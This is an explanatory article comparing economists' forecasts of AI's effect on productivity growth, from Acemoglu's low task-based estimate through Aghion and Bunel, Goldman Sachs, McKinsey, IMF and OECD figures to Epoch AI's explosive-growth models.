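# How Aghion and Bunel's estimates of AI's effect on growth compare with other forecasts

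## What did Aghion and Bunel estimate, and why is Acemoglu's figure so much lower?

Since 2024, economists have published widely different forecasts of how much artificial intelligence will add to economic growth. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, while some researchers take seriously the possibility of explosive growth, in which the world economy would expand by about 30 percent a year, roughly ten times its recent rate. In an influential paper whose estimate falls between these, *AI and Growth* (2024), the French economists Aghion and Bunel estimated that AI would raise productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year for a decade.

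Philippe Aghion teaches at the Collège de France, INSEAD and the London School of Economics, and Simon Bunel is an economist at the Banque de France. Aghion shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on how new technologies replace old ones, and co-chaired the commission on AI that reported to the French president in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *Nobel Economics Prize Goes to 3 Researchers Explaining Innovation-Driven Growth* (2025).

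If growth rises from 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year, it has risen by one percentage point. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A bakery that buys a second oven may bake more bread per hour of work without any gain in TFP, because it now uses more capital. If the bakers make more loaves with the same oven and the same hours of work, both measures rise.

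The distinction matters because Aghion and Bunel made two estimates, one in each unit. Their range of 0.8 to 1.3 points refers to labour productivity. Their other figure, 0.68 point a year, refers to TFP, and so does Acemoglu's 0.07. (A TFP gain usually brings a somewhat larger gain in labour productivity, since firms then invest more.)

### The historical analogy

Aghion and Bunel's range of 0.8 to 1.3 points assumes that AI will raise productivity growth by about as much as computers or electricity did. The calculation uses no data on AI itself. It compares labour productivity growth before each earlier technology spread with growth while it was spreading. In Europe, growth rose by 1.3 points as electricity spread, from 1.8 percent a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1 percent in 1921–32. In the United States, it rose by 0.8 point as firms took up computers and the internet, from 1.4 percent a year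 in 1984–95 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007.

Both booms ended, with European growth falling back to 1.4 percent a year in 1933–38 and American growth to 1.0 percent in 2008–17. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's boost to growth to end too, once the whole economy has adopted it, though productivity would stay at its higher level. Until then, the boost would be large for a country like France, where they put potential productivity growth at 0.5 percent a year.

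They also based the timing on history. Early electric factories kept the layout of water mills, with one central shaft driving all the machines, and gained little from the new power source. Owners rearranged the floor into assembly lines only in the 1910s, when small motors let each machine run independently. Aghion and Bunel put the delay between an invention and its economic gains at about thirty years. Machine learning became prominent in the 1990s, so they expected the gains from AI within a few years of 2024.

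That lag varies considerably. Slides from Aghion's Collège de France course, *Les vagues technologiques* (2025), date the American electricity boom to the 1930s, about fifty years after the light bulb of 1879, and the computer boom to the 1990s, about twenty-five years after the microprocessor. With lags of that length, counted from the 1990s, an AI boom would start sometime between the late 2010s and the 2040s.

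A bigger problem is that the subtraction attributes to one technology everything that made growth faster in the later period. Aghion and Bunel dropped the years 1914–20 to exclude the First World War and the reconstruction after it, but European recovery may well have continued after 1920. In the course slides, Aghion places the general spread of electricity outside the United States after the Second World War, when Europe was also rebuilding and catching up with American technology. If that is right, much of Europe's acceleration in the 1920s probably had other causes.

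A direct estimate of electricity's contribution is much smaller. Antonin Bergeaud, who helped compile the productivity series that Aghion and Bunel used, cites the economic historian Paul David in *L'intelligence artificielle au service de l'innovation* (2025) for the figure that electrification added about 0.3 to 0.4 point a year to US GDP growth between 1920 and 1950. The comparison is loose, because David's figure is for GDP, a different country and a thirty-year period. Over those thirty years it adds up to 9 to 12 points, not far from the 13 points that 1.3 a year would add in a decade, so some of the disagreement is about how quickly the gain arrived. But the pace matters for a ten-year forecast, and 0.3 to 0.4 point a year is at most half the lower end of Aghion and Bunel's range.

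### The task formula

For their TFP estimate, Aghion and Bunel used a method from Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated as a working paper in 2024). Acemoglu treats the economy as a collection of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper. Under the version of Hulten's theorem he uses, when one activity becomes a little cheaper, the TFP of the whole economy rises by the percentage saved on that activity times the activity's share of GDP. If a task accounts for 2 percent of GDP and its cost falls by 10 percent, TFP rises by 0.2 percent. The calculation therefore requires only two quantities, how much of the economy AI affects and how much it saves there.

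Acemoglu splits each of those in two, which gives the task formula:

TFP gain over ten years = exposure × share of exposed tasks worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of cost

Exposure is the share of tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI could do or substantially speed up. The second term accounts for exposed tasks that will cost more to automate than they save. The third term comes from experiments that measure only labour savings, so the last term adjusts for the buildings and equipment that most tasks also use.

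Multiplying Aghion and Bunel's inputs gives 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent over ten years, which is 0.68 percentage points a year. Multiplying Acemoglu's gives about 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years, which is just under 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's forecast is for the United States. Aghion and Bunel's is meant for developed countries, but they took several inputs from U.S. studies for lack of others.

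The MIT Stone Center, which researches inequality and work, lists the inputs side by side in its online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column of the table below shows how Acemoglu's result changes as his inputs are replaced, one after another, with Aghion and Bunel's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | TFP growth after the replacement (points a year) |
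|---|---|---|---|---|
| None replaced | – | – | – | 0.07 |
| Exposure | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.20 |
| Share worth automating | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 0.43 |
| Labour cost saved | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| Labour's share of cost | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 0.68 |

The tenfold gap comes from several moderate differences in the inputs, which all lower Acemoglu's figure and multiply together. Exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap, and exposure and profitability together account for about four fifths. These shares are based on the ratios between the inputs, because the effect of replacing each input, measured in percentage points, depends on the order in which they are replaced.

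### The reasons behind each input

Acemoglu's exposure figure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 judged which tasks a large language model could make much faster. These tasks account for 19.9 percent of GDP. A study for the International Labour Organization, which also assessed individual tasks, found 18.5 percent in advanced countries. Aghion and Bunel preferred an International Monetary Fund paper by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who used the abilities that occupations require to estimate exposure at about 60 percent in the United States and 68 percent in the United Kingdom. Aghion and Bunel concede that these shares are not weighted by GDP, but suppose that weighting would change little unless exposed tasks are concentrated in a few sectors.

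The two kinds of figure may not measure the same thing. Pizzinelli and colleagues grade whole occupations, so their 60 percent is closer to a share of jobs than to a share of tasks. An accountant's job can count as exposed even if much of the accountant's work is not. The largest difference between the two forecasts therefore comes more from a change of definition than from new evidence about what AI can do.

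Both sides drew on the same study to estimate what share of tasks would be profitable to automate. Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision, where good cost data exist, and found that at current costs American firms would gain from automating only 23 percent of the vision tasks that AI could do. Acemoglu applied that figure to AI in general. Aghion and Bunel object that this assumes the cost of AI will not fall for ten years. They instead use Svanberg and colleagues' own scenarios for falling costs. In these, about 80 percent of the tasks become profitable to automate within a decade if costs halve every year, and about 50 percent do if costs fall by 22 percent a year, the rate that Tamay Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn estimated for computing power.

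I think Aghion and Bunel have the stronger argument here, because it is hard to defend any ten-year forecast that assumes the price of such a young technology will stay constant.

The 50 percent figure is still based on applying a pattern from computer vision to every other use of AI. Aghion and Bunel expect this makes the figure too low, because AI's language abilities have improved faster than its vision.

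The estimates of labour cost savings come from three experiments with generative AI. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a productivity gain of 40 percent on professional writing tasks. Sida Peng and colleagues found a gain of 55.8 percent for programmers using a coding assistant. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a customer-service firm that gradually gave its staff an AI tool that suggested replies to customers. Aghion and Bunel read the results as showing that productivity rose by 14 percent in the first month and settled at about 25 percent after three months. Acemoglu left out the programming study because he considered its task too narrowly defined, and averaged 40 and 14 to get 27 percent. Aghion and Bunel kept it, used the later customer-service figure, and averaged 55.8, 40 and 25 to get about 40 percent.

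The labour shares seem to differ because Aghion and Bunel took theirs from an earlier draft of Acemoglu's paper. They say they kept Acemoglu's value, which they give as 0.57. In April 2024, a Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, quoted the abstract of Acemoglu's draft with a ten-year TFP gain of 0.71 percent, which is what the formula gives with a labour share of 0.57. The later version has a gain of 0.66 percent, which matches a share of 0.535.

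Acemoglu also thinks that 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments cover easy-to-learn tasks with a clear measure of success. Many other tasks depend on context and have no such objective measure, so AI has less to learn from and should save less on them. Allowing for these hard-to-learn tasks, Acemoglu lowers the forecast to under 0.53 percent over ten years, or about 0.05 percentage points a year.

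Aghion and Bunel make no such allowance, although their estimate needs it more than Acemoglu's does. Raising exposure from 20 to 60 percent of the economy brings in tasks less like those in the experiments. The average saving would then probably fall, but Aghion and Bunel raise it along with exposure.

A smaller problem is that Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel after him, treat a percentage gain in productivity as an equal percentage cut in labour cost. If workers produce 40 percent more per hour, each unit takes 1/1.4, or 71 percent, of the time it took before, so labour cost falls by only 29 percent. Reading the 40 percent this way lowers the 0.68 estimate to about 0.5 point a year. In practice the correction may be slight, because Noy and Zhang and Peng and colleagues reported time savings, which are already cuts in labour cost. Only the customer-service figure is a rise in output per hour,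 and converting it alone lowers the three-study average from 40 to about 39 percent.

### How firm is 0.68?

Aghion and Bunel's "median estimate" of 0.68 percentage points a year comes from choosing one value from a range for each of three inputs, so it isn't the median of a distribution. "Baseline", which they also use, is a more accurate term. The ranges are 0.185 to 0.68 for exposure, 0.23 to 0.80 for the share worth automating, and 0.27 to 0.40 for the labour cost saved, with labour's share fixed at 0.57. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.07 points a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.24. They chose a value near the top of the range for exposure and at the very top for the cost saving, which raises the estimate. The midpoints of the three ranges give about 0.43 points a year.

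Other economists have since put their own values into much the same formula. The MIT Stone Center's calculator now includes three scenarios by Anton Korinek, Charles I. Jones and colleagues for the six years to 2030. In the centre's annual figures, AI raises TFP growth by 0.12 percentage points in the modest scenario, 0.51 in the substantial and 2.10 in the extreme. Acemoglu's formula can therefore produce a figure well above anything Aghion and Bunel proposed, if AI affects half of the economy's tasks and cuts costs sharply.

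### Competition and new ideas

Aghion and Bunel name two things that their estimates omit. One is weak competition, which would lower the figures. After the computer boom of 1996–2007, US growth fell below its pre-boom rate. Some explanations are mismeasurement and innovations that mostly improved entertainment, but Aghion and Bunel stress weak competition. In their account, a few very large technology firms first raised productivity, then grew until they discouraged new firms from entering. Such firms have dominated AI from the start, especially in data and computing power. Aghion doesn't put a number on how much this could reduce growth. In an interview with the journalist Matthew Partridge, *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion reveals the key to GDP growth*, he said only that the boost might be "much smaller" if incumbents manage to stifle innovation.

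The other omission is AI's effect on research and innovation. If AI helps people invent things, it may keep growth higher even after firms have finished adopting it. In 2024, Aghion and Bunel thought this effect was real but hard to quantify. For example, AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory.

Aghion and Bunel left this out, so in *Ignore the doomsayers*, a later commentary written with the economist Xavier Jaravel, they say that readers should take 0.68 as a lower bound. It is a lower bound only if the inputs are right and competition stays healthy. Aghion and Bunel's range for the same calculation goes down to 0.07.

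In 2026 Aghion began to estimate how much AI would add to productivity growth through innovation. Ara's *The Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion assures that AI will bring one percentage* (2026), a report of a talk in Barcelona in June, puts the effect at 0.3 percentage points a year, continuing beyond the first ten years. In September, he told a conference in Shanghai that it would be at least 0.4 points, according to Caixin's *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI’s Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion* (2026). Adding 0.4 to the 0.68 points for goods and services gives 1.08 points a year, the total reported from the same speech by 陈 (2026) in *诺奖得主阿吉翁：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点*.

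None of these reports gives a derivation or explains the change from 0.3 to 0.4, and neither do Aghion's earlier slides. *The power of creative destruction* (Aghion, 2025) shows the effect of ideas as a permanent rise in growth but gives no number, and the slides for the Nobel lecture that December, *The Economics of Creative Destruction* (2025), mention AI's growth potential only in a closing line. The 1.08 also depends on every input behind the 0.68. With the midpoints of Aghion and Bunel's ranges, adding the same amount for ideas would give a total of about 0.8 point a year.

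## How do the Goldman Sachs, McKinsey, IMF and OECD estimates compare with theirs?

Aghion and Bunel's estimate that AI will add 0.68 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth is equivalent to about 1.0 point a year of labour productivity growth. This is two thirds of Goldman Sachs' best-known figure, but well above both McKinsey's range for generative AI and the IMF staff's estimate for Europe. It is slightly above the OECD's 2024 range and within its 2025 range.

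This ranking depends heavily on dates and definitions. Goldman Sachs' figure, for example, covers a decade that begins only once about half of firms use AI. The bank's forecast for the years to 2034 is far lower than Aghion and Bunel's.

### Estimates built from jobs and work activities

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. They used a database of the tasks in more than 900 US occupations, which rates each task's difficulty from 1 to 7. They judged that generative AI could handle 13 of the 39 types of work activity, up to difficulty 4. For example, working out the interest cost of financing a new building is rated 4. Analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is rated 6, so they assumed AI could not do it. They also excluded jobs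 that are largely outdoor or physical. On these assumptions, AI could do about a quarter of all US work, ranging from 46 percent in office administration to 1 percent in the cleaning and maintenance of buildings and grounds.

Hatzius and colleagues then assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half of the work (7 percent of US employment) and assist workers in jobs where it could do 10 to 49 percent (63 percent of employment). The remaining 30 percent of jobs would hardly change. The productivity gain is the sum of the labour saved in the replaced jobs, the output of displaced workers in new and slightly less productive jobs, and the extra output of workers who keep their jobs. It adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years.

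Most of that total comes from the workers who keep their jobs. If AI displaces nobody, the estimate falls only to 1.2 points. Hatzius and colleagues base the size of these workers' gain on five studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where output per worker typically grew 2 to 3 points a year faster. Firms that adopt a technology early may well differ from the rest, and they concede that results for older AI are hard to extend to generative AI. The estimate also depends on the difficulty limit, which determines how many jobs AI affects. With a limit of 2 instead of 4, the estimate is 0.3 points a year, and with a limit of 6 it is 2.9.

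As a check, they compared the result with history, as Aghion and Bunel did, and found that US labour productivity growth rose by around 1.5 points in the ten years after each of the electricity and computer booms began. Aghion and Bunel put the computer boom at only 0.8 points. Historical comparisons can evidently produce estimates that differ by about a factor of two for the same country and technology, depending on how one measures the boom.

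Hatzius and colleagues also noticed that both booms started about twenty years after the technology was invented, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted it. Their ten-year period therefore starts whenever about half of businesses use generative AI. If the gains take twenty years instead of ten, the annual figure halves.

They considered all this too uncertain to include in the bank's growth forecasts. By October 2023 the bank had added an effect from AI, but a much smaller one. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) puts AI's contribution to US GDP growth at 0.1 percentage points in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives the same 0.4 points for the United States and an average of 0.3 points for other developed economies. If the US contribution rises steadily between those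 dates, it averages about 0.2 points a year over the decade to 2034, or a fifth of Aghion and Bunel's converted figure. In Goldman Sachs' 2024 commentary *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP*, Briggs explained the delay by saying he expected little effect on productivity until many more firms used AI in their regular work.

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) also starts from work activities, covering more than 2,100 in about 850 occupations across the world economy. It estimates when technology could perform each activity, when using that technology would become cheaper than paying the local wage, and how quickly it would then spread. In its scenarios, automation reaches half of today's working time at some point between 2030 and 2060.

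The report contains two productivity ranges, which readers easily confuse:

- Generative AI alone adds 0.1 to 0.6 point a year to global labour productivity growth between 2023 and 2040.
- All automation technology together, including generative AI, adds 0.5 to 3.4 points a year over the same period. (Another article on McKinsey's website has 0.2 to 3.3, so two versions are in circulation.)

Both ranges assume that workers whose tasks disappear move to work at least as productive as what they did in 2022. The 3.4-point figure includes the effects of robots and other software and assumes the fastest adoption, so quoting it as a forecast for generative AI overstates that technology's effect. Even specialists can make this mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, an IMF working paper by Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), cites McKinsey for GDP gains of more than 35 percent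 over ten years in advanced economies. Generative AI at 0.6 point a year would add about 6 percent in that time. Only the top of the range for all automation comes near 35 percent.

McKinsey's range for generative AI lies entirely below Aghion and Bunel's 0.8 to 1.3 points, partly because it covers a longer period. An extra 0.6 point a year for seventeen years raises productivity by about 11 percent, roughly the same as 1.0 point a year for ten years. The top of McKinsey's range therefore implies a total gain similar to that of Aghion and Bunel's converted estimate, but McKinsey's gain arrives more slowly and applies to the whole world.

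### The IMF staff's version of the task formula

The IMF and OECD economists started from Acemoglu's task formula. Misch and colleagues applied it to 31 European countries, combining different measures of exposure and adoption into 44 scenarios. In their preferred scenario, AI raises European TFP by about 1.1 percent in total over five years. They repeated this figure in a November blog post, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025).

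The total is almost 60 percent larger than Acemoglu's for the United States, mainly because Misch and colleagues used a more generous measure of what AI can do. But they lowered the share of exposed tasks worth automating from 23 to 18 percent, because lower European wages mean that firms save less by replacing or speeding up labour.

Misch and colleagues' total is about 60 percent higher than Acemoglu's, but their annual rate is more than three times his, at 0.22 percentage points against 0.07. The gap widens because they spread their total over five years and he spreads his over ten. The formula doesn't specify a period. Misch and colleagues chose five years because the formula holds AI's abilities and the share of tasks worth automating constant, which they thought implausible for a decade. Over ten years, their total would give 0.11 percentage points a year.

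The paper gives some reason to doubt Aghion and Bunel's choice of exposure figure. Their figure of 60 percent comes from an earlier study of occupations by Carlo Pizzinelli, one of the paper's four authors, but he and his co-authors used the task-based ratings by Eloundou and colleagues for their preferred scenario. They do support Aghion and Bunel's objection to Acemoglu on cost. They note that the gains would be about three and a half times as large if AI became cheap enough for US firms to use it on 80 percent of exposed tasks.

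The estimated gains also vary widely within Europe. The preferred estimate for Luxembourg, which has high wages and a large financial sector, is about 2 percent over five years, more than four times Romania's. Misch and colleagues note that a 2025 study by Cerutti and colleagues, also at the IMF, found larger gains in richer countries too. Europe's gain would shrink by more than 30 percent if licensing rules, privacy laws and the EU's AI Act halved exposure in the work they cover, but Misch and colleagues chose that halving as an illustration and did not estimate it from data. Earlier IMF work, based on how past automation shifted workers and income between tasks, put the effect on annual growth as high as 0.8 percentage point.

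### The OECD model, step by step

The OECD economists changed the formula more. In their first version, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 point a year to US TFP growth over ten years. Slides of the same name by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) set out the calculation, which begins with each industry separately:

Industry gain over ten years = gain on each exposed task × share of tasks exposed × share of firms using AI

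The gain on each task is 30 percent. The exposure figures again come from Eloundou and colleagues. Adoption after ten years is 23 percent in the slow case and 40 percent in the fast one. In knowledge-intensive services such as finance, about half of tasks are exposed to 2023 language models, and about 80 percent if firms build extra software around them. These industries gain 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.23, or 3.5 percent, in the slow case and 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.40, or 9.6 percent, in the fast one. In farming or construction, where 10 to 30 percent of tasks are exposed, the same calculation gives about 0.7 to 3.6 percent.

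The next step adds up the industries' gains, including spillovers through supply chains. A builder who never uses AI still benefits if accountants and lawyers charge less. To account for this, the model weights each industry's gain by its sales relative to GDP. Because firms sell to one another as well as to consumers, these weights sum to more than one, and the total gain exceeds a simple average of the industry gains.

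The last step subtracts a drag known as the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. When an industry becomes more productive, its prices fall, and if customers do not buy much more of its output, its share of spending shrinks. Suppose two industries each account for half of spending, and one improves by 2 percent a year while the other stands still. Average growth is 1 percent. Once the improving industry's share has fallen to 40 percent, average growth is only 0.8 percent, even though each industry is improving at the same rate as before. In an example from the slides, TFP in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800 percent between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy's value added fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent.

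The drag grows if workers cannot move into the slow industries, as Filippucci, Gal and Schief prove for a simple version of the model in the *Supplemental Appendix* to a later paper. If AI makes lawyers far more productive and none of them can leave the profession, law firms must cut prices even further to sell all the extra work, and law's share of spending falls further too. If some lawyers can move to other jobs, the economy gets more of the things that AI has not made cheaper. The drag is worst when demand responds little to prices and workers and capital cannot move between industries. It disappears if customers keep spending the same share of their money on a service when its price falls, and it becomes a boost if they spend a larger share.

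### Why the OECD figures differ from Acemoglu's, and why they rose

Even the low OECD figure of 0.25 is nearly four times Acemoglu's 0.07, although both use 23 percent for take-up. The treatment of capital accounts for a factor of about two. Acemoglu multiplies the labour cost saved by labour's share of cost, which leaves a saving of about 14 percent per task. The OECD economists don't multiply by labour's share, and count the full 30 percent as a TFP gain. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office space sooner. That seems right for office work, at least where firms can use the freed equipment. The rest of the gap comes from wider exposure and the supply-chain spillovers.

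The high OECD figure, 0.6, is close to Aghion and Bunel's 0.68, but the inputs differ. Aghion and Bunel assume that AI affects 30 percent of the economy (0.60 × 0.50) and cuts costs there by 23 percent (0.40 × 0.57). With a 30 percent gain per task, AI has to affect the equivalent of only about 20 percent of the economy, including spillovers, to produce the OECD total. Aghion and Bunel's result therefore does not depend entirely on their disputed exposure figure, since a narrower measure can produce nearly the same estimate.

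The 30 percent figure may be too low. In the appendix, Filippucci and colleagues review seven experiments and find an average gain of 37 percent, or 31 percent without the three on coding. Some of these studies report time saved, which is a smaller percentage than the equivalent rise in output. For example, 40 percent less time per task means 67 percent more tasks an hour. When every result is expressed as extra output, the average rises to 57 percent, or 41 percent without the coding studies. But experimenters tend to choose tasks that suit AI, which is a reason to stay cautious.

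The OECD range has risen since 2024, but the rise is hard to see because the studies use different units. A spring 2025 review by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, gave 0.3 to 0.7 points of US TFP. The G7 study then gave 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity for the most exposed countries, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, compared with a 2024 range of 0.4 to 0.9 for the United States. It gave 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan, which have more manufacturing and slower adoption.

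Faster adoption explains the higher top end. For the G7 study, Filippucci and colleagues based slow adoption on the spread of electricity, medium adoption on computers and the internet, and fast adoption on mobile phones. In the fast case, about 60 percent of firms in the leading countries use AI by 2034, compared with 40 percent in the earlier fast case. That is 1.5 times as many, and 1.5 times 0.9 is 1.35. They left the 30 percent gain per task unchanged.

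The latest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 US industries and puts the gain at up to 0.9 point of TFP a year. That corresponds to about 1.35 points of labour productivity, which is above the 0.9 estimated in 2024 and almost the same as the 1.3 at the top of the 2025 range. Filippucci, Gal and Schief also find that the Baumol drag stays small if demand responds enough to prices, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

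### One scale for all the estimates

The OECD's paired figures for 2024 show how to convert between the two measures: 0.25 to 0.6 point of TFP equals 0.4 to 0.9 of labour productivity, a factor of about 1.5. Standard growth theory gives the same number. Suppose output depends on TFP (A), capital (K) and labour (L) as follows:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

If firms add capital in step with output, the percentage rise in labour productivity is roughly the percentage rise in TFP divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of two-thirds, a 1 percent rise in TFP raises labour productivity by 1.5 percent. Aghion and Bunel's labour share of 0.57 would give a factor of 1.75 and turn their 0.68 points of TFP growth into 1.2 points of labour productivity growth. The true figure is lower if firms need longer than ten years to make the extra investment. About 1.0 is a reasonable middle value,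 and Filippucci and colleagues also put Aghion and Bunel's estimate at about 1 point of labour productivity growth.

Aghion and Bunel's two methods agree more closely when their estimates are in the same unit. The task formula's 0.68 converts to 1.0, which is near the middle of the historical analogy's range of 0.8 to 1.3.

| Estimate | Original figure | Measure | Where | Horizon | As labour productivity (points a year) |
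|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 point a year | TFP | United States | 10 years | 0.1 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | 0.68 point a year | TFP | Developed countries | 10 years | 1.0 |
| Aghion and Bunel, historical analogy | 0.8–1.3 points a year | Labour productivity | Developed countries | 10 years | 0.8–1.3 |
| Hatzius and colleagues (Goldman Sachs study) | 1.5 points a year | Labour productivity | United States | 10 years from wide adoption | 1.5 |
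| Goldman Sachs (growth forecast) | 0.1 point in 2027, 0.4 in 2034 | GDP | United States | To 2034 | 0.1–0.4, if hours worked do not change |
| McKinsey, generative AI | 0.1–0.6 point a year | Labour productivity | World | 2023–2040 | 0.1–0.6 |
| McKinsey, all automation | 0.5–3.4 points a year | Labour productivity | World | 2023–2040 | 0.5–3.4 |
| Misch and colleagues (IMF) | 1.1 percent in total | TFP | 31 European countries | 5 years | 0.3 |
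| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD), 2024 | 0.25–0.6 point a year | TFP | United States | 10 years | 0.4–0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD), 2025 | 0.4–1.3 points a year | Labour productivity | Most exposed G7 countries | 10 years | 0.4–1.3 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD), 2026 | Up to 0.9 point a year | TFP | United States | 10 years | Up to 1.35 |

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AI to raise US productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about 0.15 percentage points a year, according to Cunningham's (2025) compilation, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. The compilation lists Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.68 to 1.3 percent, with total factor productivity at one end of the range and labour productivity at the other.

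### What the conversion leaves out

The forecasts cover different years, even when expressed in the same unit. Goldman Sachs' estimate of 1.5 points applies once about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. In the OECD's 2024 model, adoption reaches only 40 percent after ten years even in the fast case, so Goldman Sachs' estimate describes the period after the OECD's. The OECD economists count only firms that use AI in their core business, and with a looser count Goldman Sachs' period would start earlier. For the decade that Aghion and Bunel had in mind, the bank's GDP forecast is a better comparison than its 1.5-point estimate.

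The ranges also have different sources. Aghion and Bunel's estimates of 0.8 and 1.3 are based on two historical episodes. The OECD's ranges mostly reflect different assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and how much of their work it can do, and McKinsey's reflect assumptions about how fast automation spreads and how well displaced workers are redeployed. None of the ranges is a confidence interval, so an overlap between two of them is only weak evidence that the forecasters agree on what is likely.

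Most of these estimates also rest on judgements about the AI of 2023. The OECD's "expanded capabilities", for instance, are 2023 language models with extra software, and Goldman Sachs' difficulty limit dates from the month GPT-4 came out. Today's models are much stronger, and Hatzius and colleagues' estimate rises from 1.5 points to 2.9 in a scenario where AI can do harder tasks. Misch and colleagues add that the task formula cannot capture new industries or faster scientific discovery, which could raise growth well above any estimate in the table.

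## Why do some researchers expect far faster growth?

Aghion and Bunel, Acemoglu and the OECD economists all estimate the savings from using AI for a limited share of today's tasks. Researchers who take explosive growth seriously assume instead that AI will eventually replace human labour in nearly all tasks. Firms could then build AI workers as they build machines, so the number of people would no longer limit economic output.

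### Workers that firms can build

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument. At the time, both authors worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

Their main argument describes a feedback loop. Output pays for more AI workers, who produce more goods and more ideas, which raise output again. In the simplest version, output (Y) depends on two things:

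Y = A × K^β

K is the stock of everything that investment can increase, which would now include AI workers as well as machines. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output, and if β is lower, output less than doubles. A is TFP, which rises with spending on research (R):

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × R^λ

Here λ measures how much extra research speeds up discovery, and φ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, doubling research multiplies A by 2^(λ/φ). Doubling K and research together therefore multiplies output by 2^(β + λ/φ), which is more than two if

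λ/φ + β > 1

When that condition holds, each round of reinvestment brings a larger proportional gain than the one before, and growth keeps accelerating.

Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be about 0.32, based on a study of US productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With that value, growth accelerates if β is above 0.68. In today's economy, investment can increase the number of machines and buildings but not the number of people, so β is capital's share of income, about a third. That makes β + λ/φ roughly 0.65, below the 1 needed for growth to accelerate. If AI workers raised β to 1, the sum would be 1.32, and doubling all inputs would multiply output by about 2.5.

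Growth could also be explosive without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, and calculate that hardware to match it cost about $15,000 in 2023. At that price, output could grow by more than 30 percent a year if people invested a fifth of it, a normal rate for a Western country. But the brain estimate is very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times higher, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to invest all their output. Computing costs were halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years.

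Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. Aghion and Bunel's estimate covers a single decade, so both forecasts could be right. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that their argument applies growth models to conditions far outside those in which economists have tested them. They have since left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described in an interview with them as a company dedicated to automating all work. This gives them a commercial interest in the argument.

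### GATE, from investment to output

In March 2025 Epoch AI released a simulation of the world economy called GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with four steps:

1. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and software. Together these determine "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software.
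2. Developers use part of this computing power to train AI. Above a certain threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do an equal additional share of tasks, until it can do them all.
3. The remaining computing power runs "digital workers" on the tasks that AI can do. Their number is the number of people who would be needed for the same amount of work.
4. Digital workers, people, capital and natural resources produce output, and part of that output pays for the next round of investment.

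Epoch AI's social media announcement put growth in its GATE model at 30 percent a year, the figure people usually quote. But growth in the model changes as automation proceeds. Epoch AI's longer post, *GATE* (2025), gives a range of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year, or roughly 6 to 60 percent.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) find that with the default settings, world output may grow by more than 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year when the share reaches 50 to 70 percent. They then add three obstacles: investors are unsure how much AI can automate, developers invest too little in research because others share the benefits, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive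 only around full automation.

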